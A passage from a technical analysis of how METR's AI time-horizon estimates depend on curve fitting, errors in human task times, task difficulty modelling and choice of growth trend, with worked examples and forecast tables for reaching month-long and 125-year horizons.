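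Barry compared the curves by how well they predicted results that had not been used to fit them. He left out one family of related tasks at a time, refitted the curves for each AI system to the remaining tasks, and predicted the system's results on the omitted family. He scored the predictions by squared error and by the log score. He left out whole families because tasks within a family can be so similar that the results on some of them reveal the results on the others.

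A logistic curve with one slope shared by all AI systems did best on both scores. Barry thought that pulling each system's slope towards zero made little sense, but that pulling it towards the average might help. The predictions improved the harder he pulled, so he gave every system the same slope. This suggests that most of the variation in METR's separately fitted slopes is noise. At the frontier, the shared slope lowers Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon from 12 hours to about 8.4. However, the test averages over all systems and all families, and most of those results come from tasks much shorter than eight hours, so the curve's better scores are only indirect evidence that 8.4 hours is the better estimate.

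The Weibull curve, a local regression and most of the other logistic variants came close behind. Barry does not list isotonic regression among the methods that did about equally well, but *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, an analysis on a personal web page, reports that it beat the logistic in five-fold cross-validation, with a Brier score of 0.1115 against 0.1212. The results could differ because of how the tasks were split, since a flexible curve gains more than a rigid one when tasks from the same family appear in both the training and test sets.

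The shape of the curve can matter less in other data. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fits both a logistic curve and an exponential decay to results on a collection of mathematical programming problems. The two curves give nearly the same ranking of AI systems and similar horizons. The paper treats the logistic as a convenient form and does not claim that reasoning degrades along a logistic curve.

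Noisy slopes do more damage to forecasts that use them directly. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines a different horizon, the longest task on which an AI system is at least as reliable as METR's human contractors. That is the length at which the two fitted curves cross. With A for the AI system and H for the humans, setting the log-odds equal gives

log t = (β_A log h_A − β_H log h_H)/(β_A − β_H)

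When the two slopes are close, the denominator is nearly zero, and a small change in either slope moves the crossing far. Horizons defined this way doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50 percent horizons doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. A later post, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, takes its title from one result of the method, which is more than 800,000 years. In the discussion of that post, the measure's author calls the trend in slopes quite noisy and says it reached statistical significance across companies only with Claude Opus 4.5. Separate slopes also predict unseen tasks worse than a single shared slope does, so a date that depends on how those slopes are changing deserves little weight.

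### Errors in the human times

METR's fit also treats the length of each task as exactly known. Barry compared tasks that several people had completed and estimated that about 80 percent of individual human times lie within a factor of three of the task's true length. For tasks whose length a researcher had to estimate, the factor is four.

These errors don't cancel out. The longest recorded times tend to be too long, so a system that solves some of those tasks gets too much credit. This probably inflates the 50 percent horizons of the strongest systems. When a hard task's recorded time is too short, failing it looks like failing an easy task, which flattens the curve and lowers the 80 percent horizon.

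As a simple check, Barry treated every task longer than eight hours as exactly eight hours long. The 50 percent horizons of recent systems fell by 10 to 15 percent, and some stayed above eight hours, so gross overestimates on the longest tasks can't fully explain the high values.

He then tried a correction called SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation), which adds noise to the data in controlled steps, measures how the estimate changes, and extrapolates back to data without noise. Barry created 200 datasets at each noise level by multiplying the task lengths by random errors, scaled from the size he had estimated, and refitted the success curve to each dataset. He then fitted an exponential curve to the relationship between horizon and added noise, and extended it to minus one times the estimated noise, where the errors already in the data would disappear.

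| Success curve for Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon as fitted | After SIMEX | After SIMEX, private tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Logistic with 99.5% ceiling | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours | 5.2 hours |
| Logistic with shared slope | 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours | 5.6 hours |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours | 5.2 hours |

The correction brings the curves closer together, reducing the ratio of the highest horizon to the lowest from 1.4 to about 1.15. The shared-slope curve hardly moves, which suggests that sharing a slope already protects against much of the same error.

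SIMEX itself extrapolates along an assumed curve, into a region where no data can exist. Barry stresses how uncertain the result is. When he added roughly as much noise as the data already contain, the horizon of Opus 4.6 rose by about half on average, but the middle 95 percent of simulations ranged from no change to an increase of 150 percent. He can't rule out any true correction between zero and 60 percent. For the local regression, the method sometimes failed altogether because the noisy curve never crossed 50 percent.

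*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, carries the uncertainty about human times through to the trend as well. Including this uncertainty widens the confidence intervals of the horizons by 14 percent. METR's task times leave out failed human attempts, and accounting for them raises horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation.

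Two defensible corrections to the same human times change horizon estimates in opposite directions. SIMEX lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by about a third, while counting failed attempts raises horizons by a similar proportion.

### When difficulty does not follow human time

Even with perfect human times, fitting the logistic curve also requires assuming that a task's difficulty for AI systems rises linearly with the logarithm of the time people take. Nguyen and Fithian drop this assumption. They fit the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks together and estimate a single function f that converts human time to difficulty for all the systems. The function is a monotone spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, which can be steep in some places and flat in others but never turns downwards.

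Their first statistical model makes only this change. The second is an item response model, in which the log-odds that system j solves task i are

α_j − βθ_i

where α_j is the system's ability, θ_i is the task's difficulty and β is the same for everyone. The difficulty is f of the log human time, plus one random deviation for the task's family and another for the task itself. Two 20-minute tasks can therefore differ in difficulty, and a whole family can be harder than its human times suggest. To predict success on a new task of a given length, Nguyen and Fithian average over the difficulties that such a task might have.

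They compare both models with a baseline that is linear in log human time, using the same five-fold test across task families. The four scores are the log score, the Brier score, and a score that directly targets the horizon, at 50 percent and at 80 percent. They calculate each score in three ways, weighting tasks equally, weighting families equally, or using METR's compromise between the two, which makes 12 metrics. Both models have better point estimates than the baseline on all 12, and the baseline beats METR's original specification on 11.

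At 80 percent, the horizon score gives a penalty of 0.8 for every failure on a task shorter than the stated horizon and 0.2 for every success on a longer task. At the length where the true success rate is exactly 80 percent, a task's expected penalty is 0.16 whether it is counted as within the horizon or beyond it. Shorter tasks have a lower expected penalty if they are counted as within the horizon, and longer tasks if they are counted as beyond it, so an analyst minimizes the expected penalty by stating the true 80 percent horizon.

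A Murphy diagram plots the result of this calculation for every success level from 0 to 100 percent. Any proper scoring rule for yes-or-no outcomes is a weighted mixture of the scores along this diagram, and the Brier score is twice the area under it. A method that scores lower everywhere on the diagram would therefore win under every proper rule. Nguyen and Fithian's models come close to scoring lower throughout the range above 40 percent, but not over the whole diagram.

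Most of the improvement comes from six AI systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 period. For some of these, the new 50 percent horizon falls outside METR's 95 percent confidence interval. The three curves almost coincide for the strongest systems, so these results aren't evidence for or against METR's figures for those systems. Most of the differences for individual systems are too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and the evidence for an improvement comes from pooling them.

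### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Those six systems got their results because f is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. In METR's suite, a task that takes a person 25 minutes is barely harder for an AI system than one that takes 3 minutes. Outside that range, f is close to a straight line.

A system whose ability reaches this flat stretch will therefore pass through it quickly. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is a tenfold increase, as is going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Both are 3.3 doublings and cover the same vertical distance on METR's chart. But the first takes only a small gain in ability, much less than the second. Anyone who treats equal multiples as equal progress will see a surge between 3 and 30 minutes that is due more to the tasks than to the AI systems.

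Nguyen and Fithian distinguish two requirements for a time horizon. The time a task takes humans has to predict whether AI systems succeed at it, and the relationship has to be similar along the whole scale. On METR's software tasks, human time predicts success well overall but only weakly between 2 and 30 minutes, so the tasks meet the first requirement but not the second. Other kinds of work may not meet even the first. METR found little correlation between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues found the same across a wide range of economically relevant work.

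Fitting a curve that ignores the flat stretch seems to distort METR's chart very little. When Nguyen and Fithian rescale the abilities α_j from their second model with two constants, the result almost reproduces METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996). This match is visibly closer than the one between METR's horizons and the horizons from their own model.

A system's ability depends on its results on every task, and across the suite, a straight line approximates f well enough for the logistic fit to rank and space the systems correctly. The flat stretch matters only when converting ability back into human time. METR's fit does that conversion with a straight line, which preserves the spacing of the abilities. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that METR may be measuring ability rather than time horizons in the strict sense. If so, the straight trend on the chart is evidence that ability has risen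 steadily, and the hours on the vertical axis only approximately translate that ability into human time.

### What repeated attempts reveal

METR's likelihood treats a system's repeated attempts at the same task as independent. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that, if they were, about 60 percent of the sets of repeated attempts would be all passes or all failures. The actual share is 83 percent, so a seventh or eighth attempt at a task adds little information. Their second model allows for this by giving less weight to system-task pairs with many runs. METR's fitted curve does not account for the problem, but its confidence intervals already reflect much of it, because the bootstrap resamples whole tasks and task families as well as runs.

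The correlation also affects how to read reliability off the curve. Suppose a user needs four successful attempts in a row. If every task of a given length had the same chance of success, a 50 percent chance of four successes would require an 84 percent chance on each attempt, and with β = 0.86 the horizon would be about one-seventh as long. In an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría, summarised in Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), the horizon shrinks by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4 on average. Systems tend to solve the same tasks repeatedly, so much of the apparent unreliability at a given task length is variation between tasks.

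Zhao applies the point to a popular interpretation of the curve, in which longer tasks give an AI system more opportunities to make a fatal mistake. If the risk per minute of human time were constant, success would decay exponentially with task length. Several analysts found that success on long tasks falls more slowly than that and inferred that the risk declines as a system gets further into a task. But a mixture of high-risk and low-risk tasks can produce the same curve even if the risk within each task is constant. As length increases, the high-risk tasks quickly become almost impossible, and the remaining successes come from the low-risk ones.

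This alternative is available for METR's logistic curve when β is at most 1, that is, when the 80 percent horizon is at most a quarter of the 50 percent horizon. The condition generally held in the 2025 data, where the 80 percent horizons were between a sixth and a quarter as long as the 50 percent horizons.

Repeated attempts can help separate the two explanations, because they show how much tasks of the same length differ. Using METR's individual runs, and under assumptions that the data can't verify, Zhao finds no system for which the evidence clearly favours a declining risk. The estimates favour a rising risk for five frontier systems in the original data, but in the newer suite the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao adds that risk could also appear to rise because human time is only a loose measure of some tasks' difficulty. Researchers would have to test the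 same task at several lengths to settle the question. Until they do, the success curve summarises results on METR's tasks but doesn't explain failure in a way that would justify extending it to tasks lasting weeks.

### Few tasks at the frontier

A more basic objection is that the range that decides the result contains too few tasks. During 2025 the horizons of frontier systems moved through the range from one to four hours, where the original suite had only 14 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60 percent of its attempts at tasks of one to two hours, but its 50 percent horizon was 59 minutes because it passed none of the tasks between two and four hours, of which there were only about six, mostly cybersecurity contests. Critics add that METR had published short descriptions of the tasks, so a developer could raise its models' horizons by training on similar problems, intentionally or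 not.

By a rough calculation, a few tasks can change the estimate substantially. The range from one to four hours covers two doublings, so its 14 tasks average seven per doubling. If each task counts equally and a system solves tasks roughly in order of length, solving one more raises the horizon by a seventh of a doubling, or about 10 percent. Solving five more would raise it by over 60 percent.

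In a real example, Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 12 hours to about 7 without the public tasks, mostly because of five RE-Bench tasks. Barry reports that on four of them, Opus 4.5 passed between 0 and 50 percent of its attempts, and Opus 4.6 passed between 86 and 100 percent. For most other systems, leaving out the public tasks changes the 50 percent horizon by no more than 5 to 10 percent.

This objection appears to affect individual points much more than the trend. A METR researcher, speaking for himself, refitted the data with a crude straight line instead of the logistic curve and still found exponential growth, though with enormous error bars. Another analyst used local regression, which assumes no single formula for the whole curve, to find all the task lengths at which he couldn't reject a 50 percent success rate for each system. His intervals were somewhat wider than METR's, because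 this method can't use results from tasks of very different lengths to narrow an estimate, but the overall trend was similar. When METR moved to the larger suite in January 2026, most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals.

The trend persists under different curves because METR's tasks are spread fairly evenly over the logarithm of human time, and because AI systems have solved a steadily growing share of them. If the spread were perfectly even, one could order the tasks from shortest to longest and count off the share a system solves, and the task length at that point would be its horizon. Any sensible curve will give a similar horizon. One critic recovered the exponential trend using only each system's overall score and a fixed slope. He took this as a sign that time horizons add little to ordinary benchmark scores. That may be right, but the result also means that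 the logistic shape does not produce the exponential trend.

The non-parametric estimates use the same tasks as METR's curve, so they don't address the complaint about training on similar problems. If developers have concentrated on tasks like these, every method will show the same inflated progress.

### What the errors do to a forecast date

Most of the corrections above lower the leading system's current horizon. The table shows how much each would delay the forecast date for reaching any fixed threshold, if the forecast starts from Opus 4.6 and uses a doubling time of four months. That doubling time is close to METR's estimate for systems since 2023 and to the 4.3 months that Jonas Moss obtained from a Bayesian refit in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*.

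| Analysis of Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | Delay in the crossing date |
|---|---|---|
| METR's published curve | 12.0 hours | none |
| Task lengths capped at 8 hours | 10.2 to 10.8 hours | 0.6 to 0.9 months |
| Shared slope | 8.4 hours | 2.1 months |
| SIMEX | 7.6 hours | 2.6 months |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours | 3.0 months |
| Private tasks only, with SIMEX | 5.3 hours | 4.7 months |

These delays are small compared with the uncertainty about the doubling time. For instance, the SIMEX correction lowers the horizon by 36 percent, or 0.64 doublings. If every system's horizon were too high by the same proportion, the predicted date of reaching any threshold would be 2.6 months later.

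But Barry's results suggest that the error has grown. Noise in the task lengths did not substantially change the 50 percent horizons of systems before Opus 4.5. If the whole error appeared within one year, 0.64 of the three doublings measured in that year were not real. The true pace would be 2.36 doublings a year, or one every 5.1 months. A forecaster who took the slope from that year would need to correct both the starting point and the slope.

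| Threshold | Months to crossing, uncorrected | Delay if all horizons are 36% too high | Delay if the error arose in the last year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 7.0 | 2.6 months | 5.2 months |
| 167 hours | 15.2 | 2.6 months | 7.4 months |
| 2,000 hours | 29.5 | 2.6 months | 11.4 months |

The last column is close to a worst case for an error of this size, because a trend fitted over several years would absorb part of it. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times change by less than 10 percent, which is further evidence against a large change in slope. If a four-month doubling time were 10 percent longer, the trend would reach 2,000 hours about three months later.

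ErnestScribbler names one bias that could change the slope, but he could not test for it without more data from METR. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, they would finish those tasks faster than the people who did the easier tasks would have. The long tasks would look shorter than they should, and the horizons of the best systems would be too low. Correcting for this would make the trend steeper and the dates earlier, the opposite of what SIMEX does.

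If METR's chart really tracks ability, then turning a forecast of ability into a date for month-long tasks also requires knowing how difficulty rises with task length between 30 hours, where METR's tasks end, and 167 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the nearly straight relationship should continue there, since longer tasks could bring another flat stretch or a steep one. If it did continue, and the time horizon doubled every four months, going from 30 to 167 hours would take 9.9 months. It would take about 5 months if difficulty rose half as fast with each doubling of length, and about 20 if it rose twice as fast. METR has no tasks in that range, so all three possibilities fit the present data equally well.

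## Four growth curves that fit METR's data equally well

METR's results also don't settle the shape of the growth curve. In a February 2026 LessWrong post, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss fitted four different curves to them, and all four describe the past about equally well. But the time horizon reaches 125 years in 2029 on one curve and in 2032 on another, while a third levels off before AI systems can do month-long tasks.

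### One fit for tasks, AI systems and trend

METR estimates the horizons and the trend in two steps. Moss does both in one Bayesian model, which starts from prior probabilities for all the parameters and updates them on the data. Uncertainty about each system's ability therefore carries over into the trend. At the core is a standard formula from item response theory:

log(p_ij/(1 − p_ij)) = β_i(α_j − θ_i)

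Here p_ij is the probability that system j solves task i, and α_j and θ_i are ability and difficulty, as in Nguyen and Fithian's model. The discrimination β_i describes how sharply the task separates strong systems from weak ones. METR's fit instead gives a slope to each system. Two more equations connect difficulty to human time and ability to release date:

θ_i = c + k·log t_i + e_i

α_j = f(x_j) + u_j

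Difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time t_i a human takes, and e_i allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. Moss estimates that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long. In the second equation, f is the trend at release date x_j, and u_j is how far the system departs from it. Nguyen and Fithian's model has no such trend.

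Moss's four versions differ only in f. The table gives each curve in a generic form with the same number of parameters as his. Here x is the time in years from September 2024, the average release date, and s is the time since a fixed starting date.

| Trend model | Ability at a given date | Parameters | Growth of the time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | γ₀ + γ₁x | 2 | Exponential |
| Quadratic | γ₀ + γ₁x + γ₂x² | 3 | Superexponential |
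| Power law | γ₀ + γ₁s^γ₂ | 3 | Superexponential if γ₂ is above 1 |
| Saturating | γ₀ + γ₁/(1 + e^(−γ₂(x − γ₃))) | 4 | S-curve with a ceiling |

The power-law fit gave no support for slower-than-exponential growth. This doesn't rule out a ceiling, since an S-curve also accelerates in its lower half. Moss tried a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date too, but the data barely changed the prior for that date.

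### Near-identical scores, different dates

Moss compares the curves by their expected log predictive density under leave-one-out cross-validation, or ELPD-LOO:

ELPD-LOO = Σ log p(y_n | y_−n)

Here y_n is one result and y_−n is all the others. The analyst removes a result, computes its probability from a fit to the rest, takes the logarithm, and adds up the logarithms over all results. A higher sum is better. Software usually approximates the sum from a single fit, because refitting the model thousands of times would take too long.

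The four scores differ by at most about 6 points. Since e⁶ is about 400, the best curve gave the removed results about 400 times the probability that the worst one did. But each score is a sum of thousands of terms, so the average difference per term is small. With 228 tasks and, say, 15 AI systems, there are 3,420 pairs of system and task. A gap of 6 points is then 0.0018 per pair, so the better curve typically gave the actual result a probability 0.18 percent higher.

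The standard error of the gap is √N times the standard deviation of the pair-by-pair differences, where N is the number of pairs. If that standard deviation were 0.1, the standard error would be 5.8, and a gap of 6 could easily arise by chance. The formula also treats the pairs as independent, although every task and every system appears in many of them, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The Brier scores don't distinguish the curves either, since all four score about 0.067.

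The same kind of score can clearly separate models that predict the removed data differently. Moss had suggested a Weibull distribution for the times people take on a task, and Tomas Korenblit, a data science undergraduate, tested this on METR's individual human times. A heavy-tailed Student-t distribution scored −1,097.5, a log-normal −1,164.9 and the Weibull −1,219.3, so the gaps were 67 and 54 points.

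Moss's growth curves give these dates for a 50 percent time horizon, with 95 percent credible intervals:

| Trend model | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
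| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The average dates for the first three curves differ by up to 10 months at the one-month threshold and up to 31 months at 125 years. Each interval assumes that its curve is correct. Moss adds that all the intervals are too narrow, because he treated the human times as exactly known.

The post doesn't define a month, but its dates fit a calendar month of about 730 hours much better than METR's working month of 167 hours. If the linear trend reaches one month in September 2028, Moss's doubling time of 4.3 months puts it at 4.9 hours in February 2026 using a 730-hour month, or 1.1 hours using a 167-hour month. METR had already measured 3.6 hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025. If Moss did use calendar months, the linear trend would reach METR's 167-hour threshold about nine months earlier than the table shows.

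### Filling in a missing result

The curves get similar scores because leave-one-out cross-validation hardly tests the trend. When one result is held out, the model is still fitted to that system's results on all the other tasks, which almost completely determine its estimate of the system's ability.

Suppose that systems' abilities vary around the trend with a standard deviation of 0.5 units, and that one system's other results measure its ability with a standard error of 0.15. The best estimate of its ability gives the trend only 8 percent of the weight. If a curve is one unit too high at the system's release date, the estimate is only 0.08 units too high. For a task with a discrimination of 1 and a true success rate of 50 percent, the prediction is 52 percent. For a new system with no results, the trend gets all the weight, and the same error in the curve gives a prediction of 73 percent.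 The expected loss in log score is about 140 times as large as for the system with results.

Statisticians in other fields know this problem. Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari (2019), in *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models*, warn that leave-one-out cross-validation overestimates how well a model forecasts, because later observations help to predict earlier ones. *Leave-group-out cross-validation for latent Gaussian models* (2022) says that, for time series, leave-one-out is essentially a test of interpolation. In drug research, *A Practitioner's Guide to Bayesian Inference in Pharmacometrics using Pumas* (2023) recommends leaving out all of a patient's measurements to test predictions for new patients, and leaving out later measurements to test predictions for existing ones.

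Moss's score tests how well the model fills in missing results for AI systems already in the data. Removing one whole system at a time would be closer to forecasting, but the model could still roughly place that system using those released before and after it. Only a backtest, which removes all the newest systems together, imitates a forecast.

Moss reports no test of that kind, and with so few systems, such a test might not have separated the curves either. We can roughly reconstruct the linear and quadratic trends by assuming that they agree in December 2025, when the last system in his data came out, and that they then cross the thresholds on the dates in the table. Their time horizons differ by only 9 percent after two months and by a factor of two after a year. A factor of two is no more than the usual uncertainty in either direction about a single system.

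Both reconstructed curves predict a time horizon of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released about two months after Moss's data ends. METR's estimate was 12 hours. Because the curves predict about the same value, this result barely helps show which one is better.

### Typical tasks and random tasks

Moss also claims that METR's 80 percent horizons are roughly ten times too long. His argument depends on a distinction between two meanings of "80 percent success." The typical horizon is the length at which a system has an 80 percent chance of solving a task of average difficulty for that length. The marginal horizon is the length at which it would solve 80 percent of randomly chosen tasks of that length. The marginal horizon is the one needed by someone who knows only how long a task takes humans.

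Suppose a third of the tasks of a given length are easy, a third average and a third hard. The log-odds of success are 3 higher on the easy tasks than on the average ones, and 3 lower on the hard ones. A system that solves 80 percent of the average tasks solves 99 percent of the easy ones but only 17 percent of the hard ones, or 65 percent overall. The hard tasks lower the overall rate more than the easy ones raise it, because the rate on easy tasks can't exceed 100 percent. For the system to solve 80 percent overall, the tasks would have to be about five times shorter, assuming the slope of 0.86 used earlier. When a system solves 50 percent of the average tasks, the two effects cancel and the definitions agree.

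For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss gets a typical 80 percent horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes. METR's published figure was about 15 minutes. The choice of definition moves the dates for a one-month horizon at 80 percent success as follows:

| Trend model | Typical task | Random task |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | February 2029 (July 2028 to October 2029) | October 2030 (December 2029 to October 2031) |
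| Quadratic | February 2028 (May 2027 to February 2029) | January 2029 (December 2027 to August 2030) |
| Power law | April 2028 (August 2027 to June 2029) | June 2029 (May 2028 to February 2031) |

Under the linear trend, the marginal definition makes the forecast date 20 months later. The delay is the same at the 125-year threshold, because the marginal definition lowers every system's horizon by about the same factor and doesn't change the doubling time.

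In the comments, METR's Thomas Kwa replied that METR's method is closer to the marginal definition. Its logistic fit uses the results on all tasks near a given length, including hard ones, so the variation in difficulty already flattens the curve. METR never estimates the difficulty of an average task, which it would need to calculate a typical horizon. For the latest system in the original version of the post, probably Claude Opus 4.5, Kwa compared METR's 80 percent horizon of 42 minutes with Moss's figures of 110 minutes for a typical task and 5 minutes for a random one. Under the linear trend, the horizon would take about 13 months to grow from 5 to 42 minutes.

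A rough calculation supports Kwa. It assumes a 50 percent horizon of 60 minutes, Moss's typical 80 percent horizon of 21 minutes, and normally distributed difficulty with the spread he estimated. If every task has the same discrimination, the marginal 80 percent horizon is about 11 minutes, close to METR's 15 and far from Moss's 0.8. Moss attributes his low figure to the wide scatter in difficulty, but scatter of this size doesn't seem to be enough. Differences in discrimination between tasks may explain some of the rest, since systems can have a mediocre success rate even on short tasks if those tasks have low discrimination.

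Barry suggested that errors in researchers' estimates of task length were another cause. He recalled that, where METR could check these estimates against measured times, about 60 percent were within a factor of three. Moss used one spread for all tasks, so errors in the estimates look like differences in difficulty. Barry's own Bayesian model treats timed and estimated tasks separately. It also uses the marginal definition, but its 80 percent horizons for recent leading systems were about twice METR's. METR's March note likewise suggests that correcting for errors in human times might raise 80 percent horizons by about 20 percent, with a possible range of zero to 50 percent.

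Moss conceded in the comments that he was wrong to say METR measures the typical horizon, though he doubted that it measures the marginal one. His update added GPT-5.2, an analysis of all METR's systems back to 2019, and plots of the typical and marginal success curves. He kept the claim about 80 percent horizons in the title. The distinction between the two definitions is sound, but the evidence for a tenfold error is weak.

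### What the systems from 2019 to 2022 can rule out

Kwa also objected that the main analysis uses only TH1.1 and so leaves out systems from before 2023. He guessed that only the linear trend and a slightly superexponential power law would fit well over the whole period since GPT-2.

Moss then refitted all four curves to the combined data from both suites. Their scores were even closer, at most about 3 points apart, with Brier scores of about 0.064. He saw a bend in the data that a single smooth curve fits poorly. But these scores are a poor test of Kwa's objection, because each system's own departure from the trend, u_j, can compensate for a bad fit at its release date.

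Extending the curves backwards tests them more directly. The table shows what Moss's trends for recent systems imply for GPT-2 in February 2019, based on the rough reconstruction above. The last row gives the result if the quadratic trend crosses both thresholds at the early ends of its intervals.

| Trend fitted to recent systems | Implied horizon for GPT-2 (measured: 2 seconds) |
|---|---|
| Linear | 0.02 seconds |
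| Quadratic, average dates | 4 to 5 seconds |
| Quadratic, earliest dates | 14 minutes |

The evidence from this period is thin because it covers only three systems, and GPT-2's horizon depends on tasks of a few seconds, some of which a system can pass by guessing. Moss himself suspects that the shortest tasks carry almost no information about difficulty. But even if GPT-2's horizon were wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, it would be between 0.2 and 20 seconds, which still rules out the first and last rows.

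Kwa's objection therefore holds against the most strongly curved quadratic trends. The trend in the last row has its lowest point around early 2022, which would mean that AI systems got worse between GPT-2 and GPT-3.5. But the early data are also evidence against a constant doubling time of 4.3 months since 2019, and they are compatible with moderate acceleration.

The data are also compatible with a sudden change of pace. Korenblit fitted two straight lines joined at a break point. His fit put the break in early 2024, when the slope rose from 0.41 to 3.14, nearly eightfold. He called the result "a lean, not a clear win", because a single straight line fitted almost as well. There had been little sign of a break a year earlier, when *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first version of Kwa and colleagues' paper, found that growth from 2023 to 2025 was within 11 percent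 of the rate since 2019. That analysis left out the very short tasks. After METR moved to TH1.1 in January 2026, the long-run trend looked slightly less linear.

If the pace did change in 2024, the GPT-2 and GPT-3 results predate the current trend and don't count against a straight line through the recent systems. For this reason, Moss considers it acceptable, and probably preferable, to use only TH1.1. The horizon could then reach 125 years in 2032, on the linear trend, or in 2029, on the quadratic trend.

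### Weighting the curves

When several models fit, researchers often average them, giving more weight to those that fit better. If the weights are proportional to e^(ELPD-LOO), a gap of 6 points favours one curve over another by 400 to 1, even though the gap may be noise. Bayesian stacking instead chooses the weights that give the combined prediction the best leave-one-out score. In Korenblit's comparison, stacking gave the broken line 64 percent of the weight. Both methods base the weights on how well the curves fill in missing results, so the weights are little evidence of which curve will forecast best.

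Weighting the curves equally avoids that problem but hides how much they disagree. The average of the three dates for a 125-year horizon is December 2030, which is six months later than the power law's date and 19 months earlier than the linear trend's. The average excludes the saturating curve because it has no date.

The probability of reaching a 125-year time horizon by a given year can take all four curves into account. Judging roughly from Moss's intervals, the chance by the end of 2030 is about 80 percent under the quadratic trend, 65 percent under the power law and close to zero under the other two. By the end of 2034, it is close to 100 percent under every curve except the saturating one.

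| Prior weights (linear, quadratic, power law, saturating) | By end of 2030 | By end of 2034 |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 36% | 75% |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 15% | 90% |
| 5%, 45%, 45%, 5% | 65% | 95% |
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 70% | 15% | 30% |

A forecaster who believes in steady exponential growth and one who expects a ceiling would both give a 15 percent chance for 2030, but their forecasts for 2034 would differ by 60 percentage points.

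Moss considers a forecaster who believes in superexponential growth and gives half the weight to the quadratic trend and half to the power law. He uses a time horizon of 125 years because the AI Futures Project's forecasts link that level to an automated coder. At 80 percent success, the average date for reaching it is about April 2031 for random tasks and about June 2030 for typical ones. Giving the linear trend a third of the weight would delay the random-task date by 13 months, to about May 2032. That is slightly longer than the delay from switching from typical to random tasks. METR's data so far give little basis for choosing the weights.

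## A sigmoid that put the turning point in June 2025

Moss's saturating curve fits METR's results as well as the curves without a ceiling do, but he did not claim that growth had started to slow. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, dated 9 February 2026, Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to METR's time horizons and found that its steepest point had already passed, on 6 June 2025. The machine-learning conference ICML lists the work as a position paper under a firmer title, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. But in the text, Ge and colleagues call continued exponential growth plausible and say they mainly want to show how fragile the forecasts are.

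### A turning point implies a ceiling

Their curve has three parameters:

h = γ·σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

As before, h is the time horizon, d is the release date, and σ is the S-shaped function from METR's success curve. The ceiling is γ, and δ₁ sets the steepness. The inflection, when the horizon gains the most hours per year, is the date at which δ₁d + δ₂ is zero. Ge and colleagues fitted the curve to 15 frontier systems, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). They acknowledge that the fit is in-sample, because 15 systems are too few to hold any out for testing.

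At the inflection point σ equals one half, so the ceiling is twice the horizon on that date. *tdko's Shortform* lists METR's figures at the time as 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 (April 2025) and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4 (July 2025). If the curve passes between those values in June, its ceiling is between 3.1 and 3.7 hours. A turning point in June 2025 therefore implies that AI systems will not reach a 50% chance of success on four-hour tasks.

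The date depends heavily on how one measures the errors. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts equally for every system. Ge and colleagues minimise squared error in the horizon itself. With that method, missing GPT-5's 137 minutes by 10 percent adds 188 to the sum of squares, while overestimating GPT-2's 2 seconds by a factor of 100 adds only about 11.

In a rough reconstruction, the sigmoid has a ceiling of 200 minutes and an inflection on 6 June 2025, and it passes through the 59 minutes that METR originally reported for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The early part of the curve then doubles about every 81 days, which puts GPT-2's horizon in February 2019 at less than a thousandth of a second. That is wrong by a factor of tens of thousands, yet it adds only about 0.001 to the sum of squares. The sigmoid can therefore fit 2024 and 2025 with almost no penalty for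 missing the five years before. Moss avoided this problem by putting his ceiling on ability, which corresponds to the logarithm of the horizon.

### Base capability multiplied by reasoning

Ge and colleagues also propose a reason for a slowdown. On their hypothesis, the gains from larger systems and more training data levelled off, and training AI systems to reason step by step, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, produced a second surge. Their model multiplies the two:

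h = γ₁·b(d)·(1 + γ₂·r(d)·k)

The function b describes base capability at release date d, and r describes the quality of reasoning. The switch k is 1 if a system has reasoning training and is using it, and 0 otherwise. Ge and colleagues try three forms for b and r, which they call link functions:

- sigmoid, with b = σ(δ₁d + δ₂) and r = σ(θ₁d + θ₂)
- exponential, with b = exp(δ₁d + δ₂) and r = exp(θ₁d + θ₂)
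- B-spline, a flexible curve made by adding up six polynomial pieces with adjustable weights

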